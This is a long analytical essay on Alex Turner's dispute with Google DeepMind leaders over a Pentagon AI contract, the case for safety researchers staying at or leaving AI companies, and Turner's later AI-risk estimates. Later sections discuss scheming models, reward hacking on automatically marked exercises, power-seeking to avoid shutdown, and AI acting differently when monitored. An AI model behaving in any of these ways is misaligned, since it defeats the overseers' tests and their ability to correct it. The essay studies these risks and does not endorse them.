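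Turner's essay also contains a counterexample to his more general rule that real efforts leave visible results. He learned of one senior person at Google who was working hard to stop the deal. That person's work didn't visibly change the contract either, and nobody would know about it if Turner hadn't mentioned it. The person may not have had Dean's leverage, so this doesn't refute the guess about Dean, but it does show that someone could make a serious effort inside Google without outsiders seeing any sign of it.

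If Dean made a threat and it failed, it is unclear why he stayed for another 100 days. He might have backed down, or he might have needed the time because four people can't leave to found a company overnight. But no public evidence links his departure to the Pentagon.

Dean may instead have argued against the deal without threatening anything. In a later comment on LessWrong, Turner wrote that Dean was "against but not particularly firmly". He doesn't explain how he knows. If the claim comes from their private conversations, it is better evidence than the contract.

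Or Dean may have thought a threat was unnecessary. A DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior management had repeatedly insisted Google wouldn't give in and had urged employees to trust its leaders. That supports Turner's account of the reassurances he heard in March. If Dean also believed Google wouldn't give in, he had no reason to use up his influence on a threat until very late, and he may not have known how little time was left.

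In his shorter article, Turner argues that even if Dean and Hassabis did everything they could and failed, their pledge still bound them, including when keeping it required sacrifice. He is right, so his complaint about the pledge doesn't depend on his guess about the threat. But promising not to support a kind of weapon doesn't commit someone to using every means of stopping their employer from supporting it. Turner's claim that Dean "could have stopped the deal" depends on how much power Dean had, and nobody outside a few conversations with Pichai can test that.

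### Hassabis's defence of working with governments

Turner asked less of Hassabis, only that he consider the Framework. Hassabis replied to a researcher far below him and named two people to evaluate the proposal, which is about what one would hope for from a chief executive. He may never have learned that they dropped it. It is hard to blame him for that outcome without knowing whether he asked about the proposal again.

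The complaint about Hassabis's public statements is stronger. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked him whether he had compromised on military use for a chance to build AGI. Hassabis said, "No, I don't think so." He explained that "we've updated things recently" because the world had become more dangerous, and a few sentences later said that "nothing's changed about our principles".

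TIME published the interview on 27 April 2025, exactly a year before the press reported the Pentagon agreement. Hassabis was therefore defending the February 2025 revision of the AI Principles. Turner's essay quotes the interview after describing the signing and doesn't give its date, so a reader could easily think Hassabis was talking about the contract, though the shorter article is clearer about this.

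Turner says it can't be true both that Hassabis removed the prohibitions and that nothing changed. A charitable reader could reply that Hassabis meant the test hadn't changed, since the benefits must still substantially outweigh the risk of harm. They could also point out that he openly mentioned the update in the same answer. But Turner is right that the purpose of committing yourself beforehand is that "you can't talk yourself out of it later". The 2018 ban on weapons didn't depend on weighing benefits against harm, so removing it was a change of principle.

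Hassabis's argument for the change is mainly geopolitical. He told Perrigo that we can no longer take for granted that democratic values will win. He told Axios in February 2025 that those values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely able to.

He also said that much of AI had become a commodity because anyone can download capable models, and "the whole world can use it for anything". In its bespoke work, he said, Google would concentrate on what it does better than anyone else, such as defence against cyberattacks and biological threats. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but noted that some countries were building them. He was "very comfortable" that Google had the right committees and senior people to weigh difficult cases.

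He seems to have held the same view shortly before the dispute. In January 2026 he told staff that "it's incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments", according to Claw Times's summary of a Business Insider report. After the deal, the public defence came from Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, who wrote to staff that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026).

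Turner replies that this is a false choice. Even if the United States would lose the world to authoritarian governments without autonomous weapons, he says, it wouldn't follow that Google should give the Pentagon everything it demands. Google could sell its AI for acceptable uses and withhold it for others. Even if it had no choice about signing, it could still have lobbied Congress for legal limits.

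This argument is logically sound, and Hassabis's own examples support it. Google could defend hospitals against hackers or help detect an engineered virus under a contract that covers only those tasks, rather than "any lawful government purpose".

The Pentagon might not have bought some uses without the rest, and Turner agrees that it would have refused his Framework. If so, Google had to choose between selling nearly everything for classified networks and selling nothing for them, and Hassabis has to justify selling nearly everything.

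It does this poorly, because OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply the Pentagon, so the democracies would have had AI even if Google had declined. The point about commodities weakens the argument further, because if anyone can download a fairly good model, the Pentagon can too. Someone defending Hassabis could reply that Google's refusal would have protected nobody either. That's true, but then the deal needs some other justification, such as revenue or safety from retaliation, and Hassabis hasn't offered one. The choice also wasn't quite all or nothing, since OpenAI says it had obtained better terms on surveillance and filters two months earlier.

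Nobody outside Google knows whether Hassabis argued for or against the contract. Turner's impression, in the same LessWrong comment, is that Hassabis was "on-board while convincing himself it was the right thing". But Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project told the Verge that many signs suggested Dean and Hassabis may have felt opposed. There are such signs for Dean, but what Hassabis said in January suggests he was not opposed.

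### Russell and the poll that never took place

Turner criticises Russell, who had no part in Google's decision, for staying silent. Russell has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade and presented the *Slaughterbots* films, which dramatise the danger of small killer drones, to the United Nations. In September 2025 he joined other signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines in asking governments to agree to ban uses of AI that include lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He also chairs the steering committee of IASEAI, which was founded in 2024 to be "a unified voice" for safe and ethical AI and has a working group on autonomous weapons and escalation.

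Turner read about the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic on Wednesday 25 February, during IASEAI's conference at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. He expected everyone there to be discussing it, but nobody else brought it up. At lunchtime he interrupted a conversation to ask Russell to make a statement, both personally and on behalf of the association. By Turner's account, Russell agreed without hedging and said he would hold a vote as soon as possible, announce it at the closing session, and try to bring in Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

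Turner recorded the closing session, so its contents are better documented. He asked what Russell would say to Google and OpenAI, which were still negotiating. Russell said IASEAI was "likely to be polling" its members on whether to support Anthropic's right to refuse certain uses. He thought the law should protect a company from "economic destruction" if it doesn't want to sell its product for some purpose. He thought it was "up to them" whether Google and OpenAI took the same stand. This surprised Turner, who had expected him to urge them to refuse.

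Mark Nitzberg, the association's interim executive director, then told the audience, "We will be asking the opinions of members," and directed non-members to the membership desk. He asked for a show of hands, which was almost unanimous in favour of a statement. Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" and said they would try to hold an online poll "if we have time". Turner paid $75 to join so that he could vote.

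Nitzberg had already texted him the plan. The poll would close on Thursday night. With two-thirds support, Russell would sign a statement for IASEAI, and otherwise he would sign one personally that others could join. On Thursday Turner couldn't find the poll, and Nitzberg told him that the association would have to act after Friday's deadline. By Friday Turner had gathered that neither Russell nor IASEAI would act at all. He lists the reasons Nitzberg gave him over time:

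- IASEAI needed longer to draft a statement.
- It didn't know which principle to cite.
- Joining a news story about Anthropic and the Pentagon had "pros and cons".
- Nitzberg wanted to concentrate on improving the association's procedures for such situations.
- Anthropic had now made its own statement, so IASEAI didn't need to.

The need for more time was a good reason to miss Friday's deadline, and Turner accepts it, but it doesn't explain the following weeks. By 5 March, leaders from national security, business and civil society had written to Congress to object to the designation (Foundation for American Innovation, *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic*, 2026). The amicus briefs followed, and Google didn't sign the Pentagon deal for another seven weeks.

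The uncertainty about principles is odd, because Russell had stated one clearly on stage. The last reason is the weakest, since *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave Anthropic's own position, and a company's defence of itself can't show that independent experts agree with it. The concern about procedures is easier to believe. A two-year-old association might well find after the conference that it had no agreed way to speak for its members on a political dispute.

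Turner writes that Russell "promised a poll". On the recording, Russell was more careful, while Nitzberg promised one without conditions. Only the people involved can confirm the lunchtime conversation and the texts. But IASEAI did tell an audience it would ask members for their opinions, encouraged people to pay to join, and then, by Turner's account, dropped the poll without announcing it. Nitzberg later refunded Turner's fee when Turner asked for it back. Turner's complaint about the poll is fair even to someone who thinks a statement would have been a bad idea.

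A statement probably wouldn't have changed what Google did, because it would have defended Anthropic's freedom to refuse the Pentagon without asking Google to refuse as well. Russell may have kept the question narrow because two-thirds of the members were more likely to agree on a company's right to choose its customers than on military policy. If so, "up to them" was tactical, not a sign that he had stopped caring about autonomous weapons.

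Turner kept writing to Nitzberg for two months. He suggested that Russell could contact decision-makers at Google privately, and said that even introductions would help. On 30 March he wrote that he would like to find a way to "accomplish our shared goals". Turner says Nitzberg never replied. Russell might have contacted people at Google without telling either of them, but there is no sign that he did.

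Turner's case against Bengio and Hinton is much weaker. Bengio hardly knew who Turner was and had promised him nothing. He was leaving the building when Turner ran after him to ask for a statement. Bengio told him to email, and his office soon declined without giving a reason.

Hinton was speaking at the conference remotely, and Turner hoped to reach him through Bengio or Russell. Turner doesn't report that anyone passed on the request. Hinton had already said in April 2025 that he was "very disappointed" with Google for going back on its promise about military AI. Turner is right that both men had signed the Global Call and that, as far as he knows, neither commented publicly on this dispute. But signing a call for international agreements doesn't commit anyone to comment on each contract that might conflict with them.

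### Saving influence, and the fear of retaliation

Some readers may think that Dean, Hassabis and Russell were saving their influence for a more important moment. Turner answers that this explains avoiding a public statement that would use up influence, but not "refusing costless private help", such as an introduction. An introduction does use a little influence, because whoever makes it vouches for the campaign and other people may find out.

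A better version of this defence applies to Russell. He ultimately wants an international ban on autonomous weapons, which would mean little without the United States, so he may have wanted to stay on speaking terms with its government. Still, this was the first public clash between a military and a maker of general AI models over limits on these weapons, and it's hard to say what a campaigner against them would be saving his influence for if he didn't use it then.

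Turner accepts that nobody had a duty to adopt his plan, and says he would have been satisfied with "any kind of action at all". By that standard, the complaint against Bengio fails, as does most of the complaint against Dean, who did act. It does less to clear Russell and IASEAI, because by Turner's account they had agreed to act and then didn't.

Turner suspects that part of the explanation is fear of the Trump administration, though he doesn't think these people are cowards in general. Hinton left the United States in the 1980s partly because he disapproved of military funding for AI. Such fear would have been reasonable in 2026. Hegseth had just tried to ruin a company for refusing him, and the administration had frozen research grants to universities it was quarrelling with, which would matter to Russell, a professor at Berkeley. An executive who provoked the Pentagon would also have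 risked the jobs of colleagues who had no say in the matter.

Fear excuses public silence better than private silence, because the Pentagon would probably never have heard about a firm conversation between Dean and Pichai or a phone call from Russell to Hassabis. Those conversations may have taken place, but only the participants can confirm that.

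## Should safety researchers stay inside AI companies or resign?

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, compares two ways people can respond when their organisation gets worse. They can leave ("exit") or stay and object ("voice"). Voice works partly because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and those who stay object less. Loyalty keeps people in the organisation long enough to object, and it helps most when everyone knows it has limits.

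Hirschman also pointed out that an official who quits a government drifting into war still has to live with the war, whereas someone who quits a badly run club is rid of it. The official may therefore stay to prevent the worst, and can become trapped, because staying seems more important as things get worse. Hirschman had in mind the American officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discounted them. A safety researcher who thinks AI could be catastrophic is in a similar position, because leaving Google wouldn't protect them from what it builds.

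### The case for staying

AI companies make many decisions that never reach the press, such as whether to delay a release or how closely to monitor a model, and outsiders have no part in them. Google withdrew from the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review. If everyone who objects to military work resigns, only people who don't object will be left to carry out the next review.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, extended this argument to careless companies in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagined a developer in a hurry, where only about ten employees worry that its models might act against its wishes. Their managers won't slow down for them but will accept precautions that need few resources and cause little trouble. Shlegeris thought these ten people could still reduce the danger considerably, and that more safety researchers should be willing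 to take such jobs.

Some safety work also needs access to the strongest models. Turner's team tested its consistency training on Gemma, which anyone can download, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which outsiders can't freely retrain. A method that works on a small open model may fail on a larger one. A company is also more likely to adopt a method that its staff have tried on its own product.

The effect of resigning also depends on who replaces the researcher. Google DeepMind can fill most vacancies quickly. If the new researcher is as capable but less inclined to object, the research hardly suffers, but the company has one fewer internal critic.

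Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at OpenAI, defends working from the inside. It was written days after OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. The researcher would have preferred another company to do this kind of work, but saw a chance to make progress on the danger AI poses to democracy. The researcher wanted OpenAI to track the risk of mass collection, analysis and de-anonymisation of people's data, much as it already tracks the risk that its models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An employee is much better placed than a former employee to get such a change made. The researcher also warned that it was too soon to "declare victory", and that the contract would not be the true test.

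### Hassabis's seat at the table, and Kirsch's reply

Hassabis has made the best-known argument for influence through trust. After his attempt to make DeepMind independent failed, he redirected his energy from the negotiations to building what he called "real trust" within Google. He told his biographer that someone already involved in decisions can help settle safety issues when they come up, and that people who have succeeded together have earned each other's confidence. He described the change as growing up from an idealist into a realist. Since he doubts that a board or a safety charter would hold in a crisis, he presumably doesn't think he gave up much.

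He has a point about the limits of rules. Google wrote its 2018 weapons clause for systems with a "principal purpose", so it fitted a general model like Gemini badly. A sensible person involved in the decision can deal with a case that nobody foresaw.

Andreas Kirsch disagreed in "Trust is not Governance", an essay he wrote while he still worked at Google DeepMind. He argues that Pichai may trust Hassabis, but that this gives Hassabis no power to stop a contract. Kirsch calls the Pentagon agreement the "litmus test" of Hassabis's bet. He puts it at the end of a longer record that includes the 2018 AI Principles, their revision, and an ethics board that was reportedly a condition of the 2014 sale. By his account, the board held one informal meeting in 2015, after which Google and DeepMind effectively abandoned it.

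This record damages Hassabis's strategy, but he could cite much of it himself, because the ethics board and the 2018 principles were formal arrangements and they failed too. Google dropped both without needing anyone else's agreement, so the record mainly counts against safeguards that a company can remove alone, whether they are rules or relationships.

Hassabis seems to accept part of this. On 14 July, the day before Turner published his essay, Hassabis called for an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Someone can consistently distrust a company's own board and want an outside regulator, because a regulator also restrains competitors. But a body inside the US government would be unlikely to limit how that government uses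 AI it has bought.

Influence through trust also depends on who holds which job. Hassabis gave up running the laboratory three weeks after he made that proposal. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is also moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, and that critics fear the team will lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. Kent Walker, who defended the Pentagon deal to staff, heads global affairs. The team may do equally good work there, but its members can lose their place beside the researchers without doing anything wrong.

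### The case for leaving

Turner asks people who want to stay and steer, "What steering?" He argues that the Pentagon deal may have been the clearest red line Gemini will ever face, and the employees who objected didn't get a single binding provision. If they had no influence then, he doesn't see when they would. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but says Google's terms were close to the worst he had imagined.

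Even a clear moral case can be hard for employees to influence. The Pentagon had just tried to ruin a supplier for refusing, so this decision was about as hard to change as any an employee could face. Safety staff might fail to influence the deal and still win arguments about release dates and monitoring. How much Turner's evidence should worry them depends on why they are staying. Those who want to improve next month's safety tests can reasonably set the Pentagon deal aside, but it should concern anyone staying to influence a dangerous decision about AGI, because governments and competitors will probably be pressing just as hard then.

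He also argues that staying makes later promises worthless. When people pledge not to support autonomous weapons and then stay after a deal like Google's, everyone who negotiates with them learns that they won't act "even at their own brightest line". Pichai received a letter with more than 600 signatures in April, but as far as anyone knows, only a few of his staff then left over the deal, so he has less reason to fear the next letter. A resignation corrects this only partly, because the person who has shown they were serious won't be there for the next negotiation. Any benefit goes to the colleagues who stay, whose own threats become a little easier to believe.

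Leaving can also make it easier to speak. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that staff at DeepMind's London office are increasingly frustrated with legally binding limits on what they may say in public. However, Kirsch criticised the deal publicly for months before he resigned, and some agreements continue to apply after people leave.

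Other people leave because they don't want to take part, whatever effect their departure has. Liguori told Biddle that she couldn't bear to stay at a company whose work would contribute to killing and make it "easier to escalate the brutality of war." This concern also applies to safety researchers, because a model that resists trickery and follows instructions reliably is a better product for every customer, including an army.

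### A comparison with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI company has signed a military contract that one of its safety researchers objects to, and she expects another in a year or two. Binding limits on that next contract would be worth 100 points. If she stays, she has a 2% chance of winning them. Her research is worth 6 points, but a replacement would do work worth 4, so her presence adds 2. She also makes the model slightly more useful for things she opposes, which subtracts half a point.

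If she leaves, her research elsewhere is worth 1.5 points and her freedom to speak is worth another half point. Her departure also raises the chance of binding limits by one percentage point, because the company has seen that it loses staff over such contracts.

| Effect | If she stays | If she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the next contract | 2% of 100 = 2 | 0 |
| Safety research | 6 − 4 = 2 | 1.5 |
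| Help with uses she opposes | −0.5 | 0 |
| Freedom to speak | 0 | 0.5 |
| Deterrent effect of her departure | 0 | 1% of 100 = 1 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3 |

On these numbers she should stay, but only by a small margin. If her chance of influencing the contract is 1% instead of 2%, staying is worth 2.5 points and she should leave. If a replacement's research would be worth only 2 points, staying is worth 5.5. If her departure would raise the chance of limits by three percentage points, perhaps because several colleagues would follow, leaving is worth 5. Nobody can estimate these chances to within a percentage point, so two sensible people in the same office can reach opposite conclusions.

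She could also tell her managers that she will leave if they sign the next contract without limits. If the threat works, she gains 100 points and keeps her job. If it fails, she leaves and gets 3 points instead of 3.5. The threat is better than simply staying if it has more than about a 0.5% chance of working. This calculation leaves out her salary and the risk that her managers will stop inviting her to meetings, which are probably the main reasons people rarely make such threats.

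For an ordinary researcher, even a 0.5% chance may be optimistic, because Turner didn't expect Google to care much about losing 100 engineers. For Dean the chance was surely higher. Someone who is hard to replace can do more good than most people, both by staying and by threatening to leave, but does little of that good by staying quietly.

A company in a hurry may also miss the people who make its models more capable far more than the safety researchers who ask it to slow down. The staff who worry most about a decision therefore often lack the leverage to change it, which is one reason Turner needed Dean.

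### What earlier departures changed

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75, so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He wasn't protesting, and said Google had acted very responsibly. His warnings got attention around the world. Within a month he signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed it too, while running AI companies. ChatGPT had also made AI a major news story months before Hinton left. His departure had no visible effect on Google's policies, and less than two years later the company dropped its ban on AI for weapons.

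Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Later that month, it set up a board safety committee that included CEO Sam Altman. At least in the short run, Leike's departure didn't fix the problems he had described. He continued his research at Anthropic.

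Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team a month earlier, achieved a narrower but clearer result. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and under its exit documents, those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. When the news site Vox reported the terms in May, OpenAI abandoned them within about a week and released most former employees from the promise.

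Something similar seems to have happened at Google this autumn. *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026) credits Liguori's resignation with Google's U-turn on silencing former staff. At both companies, a departure helped to change the rules on what former employees may say. Those rules look bad in the press and are easy to drop, and neither company gave up a customer.

The departures over OpenAI's Pentagon agreement fit this pattern. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned in early March 2026, saying that surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation than they got. By then OpenAI had moved to strengthen the surveillance clause. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) reports that Altman had conceded the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and attributes his wish to amend it to the backlash.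 The backlash was voice, from the public and from staff still at the company. There is no sign that OpenAI changed the contract again because Kalinowski left.

The most consequential exit may be the earliest one, when Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Five years later, Anthropic was the company that refused the Pentagon. But its founding also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, which probably sped up the race to build powerful AI. And if Amodei and his colleagues had stayed, they might have persuaded OpenAI to refuse.

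None of these cases is good evidence of what caused the outcome. People tend to resign when a company is already under pressure from the press, its customers and the rest of its staff, so it is hard to separate the effect of resignations from the effect of that pressure. They also often resign after a decision, when it is too late to affect it. Staying and resigning both look less effective than they are, because the successes of people who stay are mostly secret, and so are the contracts that managers never pursued for fear of another revolt. Eight years after Project Maven, some Pentagon officials still hesitated to rely on Google because of it, which is a little evidence that revolts also deter customers.

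### Strikes, unions and public conditions

An employee who strikes keeps the job and can return to work if the company concedes, or strike again if it doesn't. Fortune (2026) reported that the campaign at DeepMind includes "research strikes", in which employees would abstain from work on core products such as Gemini. Gemini is the right target because a week without improvements to it would hurt Google sooner than a week without safety research, which might mostly harm the public.

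British law also protects strikes only if they are mainly about employment matters, such as pay and duties, and follow a proper ballot. A strike against the Pentagon contract itself would probably not qualify, but one for the right to refuse certain work would have a better chance because it concerns employees' duties.

The union's demands include both kinds. It wants Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its old commitment on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and let employees refuse work on moral grounds, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The right to refuse is probably the easiest for Google to grant, since Google would keep its customers and could give the work to someone else. For the same reason, that right wouldn't do much to stop a contract unless a large share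 of the specialists used it.

Support for union recognition looks strong, though it's hard to measure. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that 98% voted to seek recognition, but only union members voted. The law would require Google to respect the result of a formal ballot, as Bot Mutiny notes, whereas Pichai can ignore a petition.

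A union may also be harder to split than the group of senior employees Turner imagines, some of whom Pichai wins over with bonuses. Two organisers told Steinhorn that they drew inspiration from Serbia's "faceless" student movement, which had no leader. If the union has no leader either, the company can't buy one off. Steinhorn also writes that managers have apparently been timid about opposing the union, especially since a BBC report on the company. If so, people who resigned and spoke to the press may have helped colleagues who stayed.

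Employees can also announce in advance what would make them leave. This lets the company take their departure into account before it decides, and makes it embarrassing for them to back down. The best example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He was chief executive again within days.

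So a large group can hold together, contrary to what Turner feared, but conditions at OpenAI made this unusually easy. Microsoft had offered everyone a job, so employees risked little by leaving, and many had shares that would have lost value without Altman. An employee who threatens to quit over a military contract usually has no such offer and may lose a lot of money.

The condition also has to be precise. If a hundred researchers had promised to leave unless Google's contract addressed autonomous weapons, the "should not" clause would arguably have met their condition. They would have needed to ask for something like a binding prohibition, which means drawing a line in advance, something Hassabis advises against.

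### Agreeing and quietly not complying

A LessWrong commenter suggested that Google could sign the deal and then comply slowly and badly, giving the example of Bulgaria, which allied itself with Nazi Germany but let administrative problems get in the way of deporting its Jews. Turner agreed that deliberate incompetence is often a smart strategy, but replied that neither Google's contract nor its executives made it likely in this case. He added that declining to sell a product to the military shouldn't count as antagonising the government.

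The Bulgarian example is weaker than it sounds. Bulgaria deported more than 11,000 Jews from territory it occupied. Its government's decision in 1943 to halt the deportation of Jews from Bulgaria itself had much to do with open protests by members of parliament and Orthodox bishops, which were closer to voice than to quiet delay.

The strategy is also a poor fit for AI. A supplier that secretly made its model worse would be doing what the Pentagon accused Anthropic of being ready to do, and a bad answer could kill soldiers or civilians. The strategy involves pretending to cooperate, which safety researchers spend much of their time trying to stop models from doing.

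### Why Turner puts structures first

Turner acknowledges that Anthropic took a stand, but he complains that people with ethical motives "just don't do it reliably." His main evidence is his own campaign, in which he approached people with high standing who could afford to lose a job. If people in that position mostly don't act, it would be unwise to depend on employees who need their jobs to pay a mortgage or keep a visa.

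Turner's evidence comes from a handful of people and one contract, in a year when the government was punishing refusal. But safeguards are meant for situations like this, so the small sample counts more against his view of these individuals than against his conclusion about institutions.

A binding rule also helps regardless of how brave people are, because it settles the difficult decision early, when there is little pressure, and anyone who wants to reverse it later has to do so openly or break a contract or a law. An employee who relies on influence inside the company has to make that decision when the pressure is greatest, often in private.

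Anthropic's example doesn't show whether a company's structure or its leaders' virtue matters more. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of its directors. That may have made it easier to refuse the Pentagon. But Amodei and his colleagues still had to decide to refuse, because nothing in this structure required it.

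Someone also has to create these structures. Chatham House points out that companies and governments are settling the most consequential limits on AI in contract negotiations rather than legislatures, and that the international agreements on them are not binding. Until that changes, people inside a company are often the only ones who can insist on a limit. Turner's Framework also relied on insiders, because most members of its Review Body would have been AI researchers, who would have had to stay at Google to serve.

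## What has Turner argued about AI risk since leaving?

Turner spent the first half of 2026 arguing about what governments may do with AI, then argued publicly in the autumn that people might lose control of it altogether. In a Guardian opinion essay on 14 September, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. On 23 October, at a New Delhi summit organised by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he gave the same odds of AI killing humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

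These are high figures from someone who had spent several years criticising well-known arguments for AI catastrophe, including some that others had based on his own theorems.

### His earlier objections

The power-seeking theorems are about the best strategies for randomly chosen goals. For example, a robot might face two doors. The left door leads to a cupboard where its owner switches it off, and the right door leads to a hall with three rooms. If we give the robot a goal by ranking the four destinations at random, its favourite will be behind the right door three times out of four. So for most goals, the robot's best strategy is to take the right door, which keeps more options open and lets it avoid being switched off.

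But companies don't choose a model's goals at random. If the owner rewards the robot 10,000 times for going into the cupboard, it may well learn to go there, even though the other door is better under three-quarters of the possible rankings. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theorems to agents that don't act perfectly, as long as somebody could redirect them towards many different outcomes. This made the theorems more realistic but didn't establish which goals training produces.

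The same year, Turner published the essay "Reward is not the optimization target", which disputes a common view of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a system tries things and gets a numerical reward, and an algorithm strengthens whatever processing led to high reward. Many people had concluded that a capable system trained this way would come to pursue reward for its own sake. It might then take control of whatever produces the reward and get rid of any humans who could interfere.

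Turner replied that reward changes a system without necessarily becoming its goal. He gave the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is attending to rubbish and bins when the trainer presses the button, so training strengthens its habits of finding rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns that the button exists, it has no obvious reason to seize it, because the goals it has learned are about rubbish.

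This depends on what the system attends to when it gets the reward. A coding model that practises on thousands of automatically marked exercises may do well by working out how the marking program checks its answers. Training would then strengthen that habit, and the model could end up with high marks as its goal. So the essay refutes the claim that reward must become the goal, but it doesn't show that this never happens.

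In "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong", from March 2024, Turner criticised another argument, about scheming. A scheming model behaves well during training only to preserve aims that differ from its developers'. A huge number of possible aims would give a model this motive, and far fewer would make it behave well because it shares its developers' aims. Some researchers inferred that training was more likely to produce a schemer.

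Turner and other critics answered that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that programs trained to label photos fail on new ones, because there are vastly more ways to label the training photos correctly and fail on every new one than to succeed on both. In fact, trained programs routinely recognise cats they have never seen. The critics concluded that counting the possibilities is of little use without knowing which ones training favours. Turner thought the future looked considerably friendlier without spontaneous scheming, though he still worried about people turning models into agents that pursue goals.

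### Shapira's case for doom

Liron Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, a podcast about whether AI will destroy humanity, and puts the chance at 50%. A debate between him and Turner would be a good test of how broadly Turner's objections apply, but no recording of one has surfaced. Doom Debates' *The Week in AI that Changed the World, With Robert Wright* (2026) lists episodes from 8 August to 12 September, none of them with Turner. Their published views suggest where they would disagree.

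In *Will AI actually destroy humanity?*, Shapira debated a series of challengers at a conference in Berkeley in June. He argued that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that nobody will manage to align the first such systems, and that the result would be lethal even if they were aligned.

Turner's objections mostly concern whether people can align the first systems. He showed that some popular reasons for despair are bad, but not that alignment is easy. Shapira relies heavily on Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, and told one guest that Yudkowsky's theory had predicted current findings twenty years ago. In his essays from 2022 to 2024, Turner mainly warned against trusting that kind of theory without checking how training actually works.

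Turner and Shapira may agree more about what happens if alignment succeeds. Turner's dispute with Google was about AI that does exactly what its customer wants, such as profiling a whole population. But he objected to oppression and unaccountable killing, while Shapira predicts extinction.

Turner and Shapira might also differ on how suddenly things could go wrong. At the NDTV summit, Turner warned of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development beyond human control. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira gives only a 10% chance to "foom", a very abrupt version of this, so most of his 50% estimate of doom must come from slower routes to disaster.

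### What does "one in three" refer to?

An AI takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, since an AI system could take control of governments and leave most people alive. If AI can only kill everyone by first taking over, the chance that it kills everyone within ten years can't be higher than the chance that it ever takes over.

Turner gave about one in three for both. Taken literally, this means that nearly every takeover he expects would happen by 2036 and kill everyone. If he thought half of them would happen by then, and half of those would kill everyone, his ten-year figure would be about 8%. He may believe that a takeover would be early and deadly, or that AI could wipe people out without taking over, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. But it seems more likely that he uses "one in three" as a round number for the chance of a catastrophe.

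Other people's figures are just as hard to compare, because people define "doom" differently. It usually means extinction or something about as bad. The table combines Turner's estimates with those in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and on Doom Debates.

| Person | Chance | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, September | About one in three | AI takeover | None given |
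| Turner, October | One in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Human extinction | None given |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go very badly | None given |
| Adam Khoja, AI forecaster | 40% | Doom | None given |
| Liron Shapira | 50% | Doom | None given |

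Hubinger's is the only other estimate here that covers ten years. He said "over 10%", so he and Turner may not disagree. Turner's October figure works out at about 4% a year if the risk is constant, though he presumably thinks the risk will rise as models improve.

### Have his views changed?

When Turner gave his reasons in October, he mostly avoided the arguments he used to criticise. Spencer (2026) reports several of these reasons in *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade*, an article for a celebrity news site. Turner said developers don't fully understand their systems or how those systems might behave when given complex tasks. He said AI could act differently when it knows someone is monitoring it, which makes tests less reliable. He also noted that some laboratories already use one AI system to check another's work instead of relying on people. Jagran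 (2026), a Hindi-language newspaper, covered the same speech and reported that he was also concerned about competition between companies.

A company that doesn't understand its model and is hurrying to release it before a competitor does could lose control of it, whichever theory of training is right. None of this depends on the AI seeking reward or on counting possible goals.

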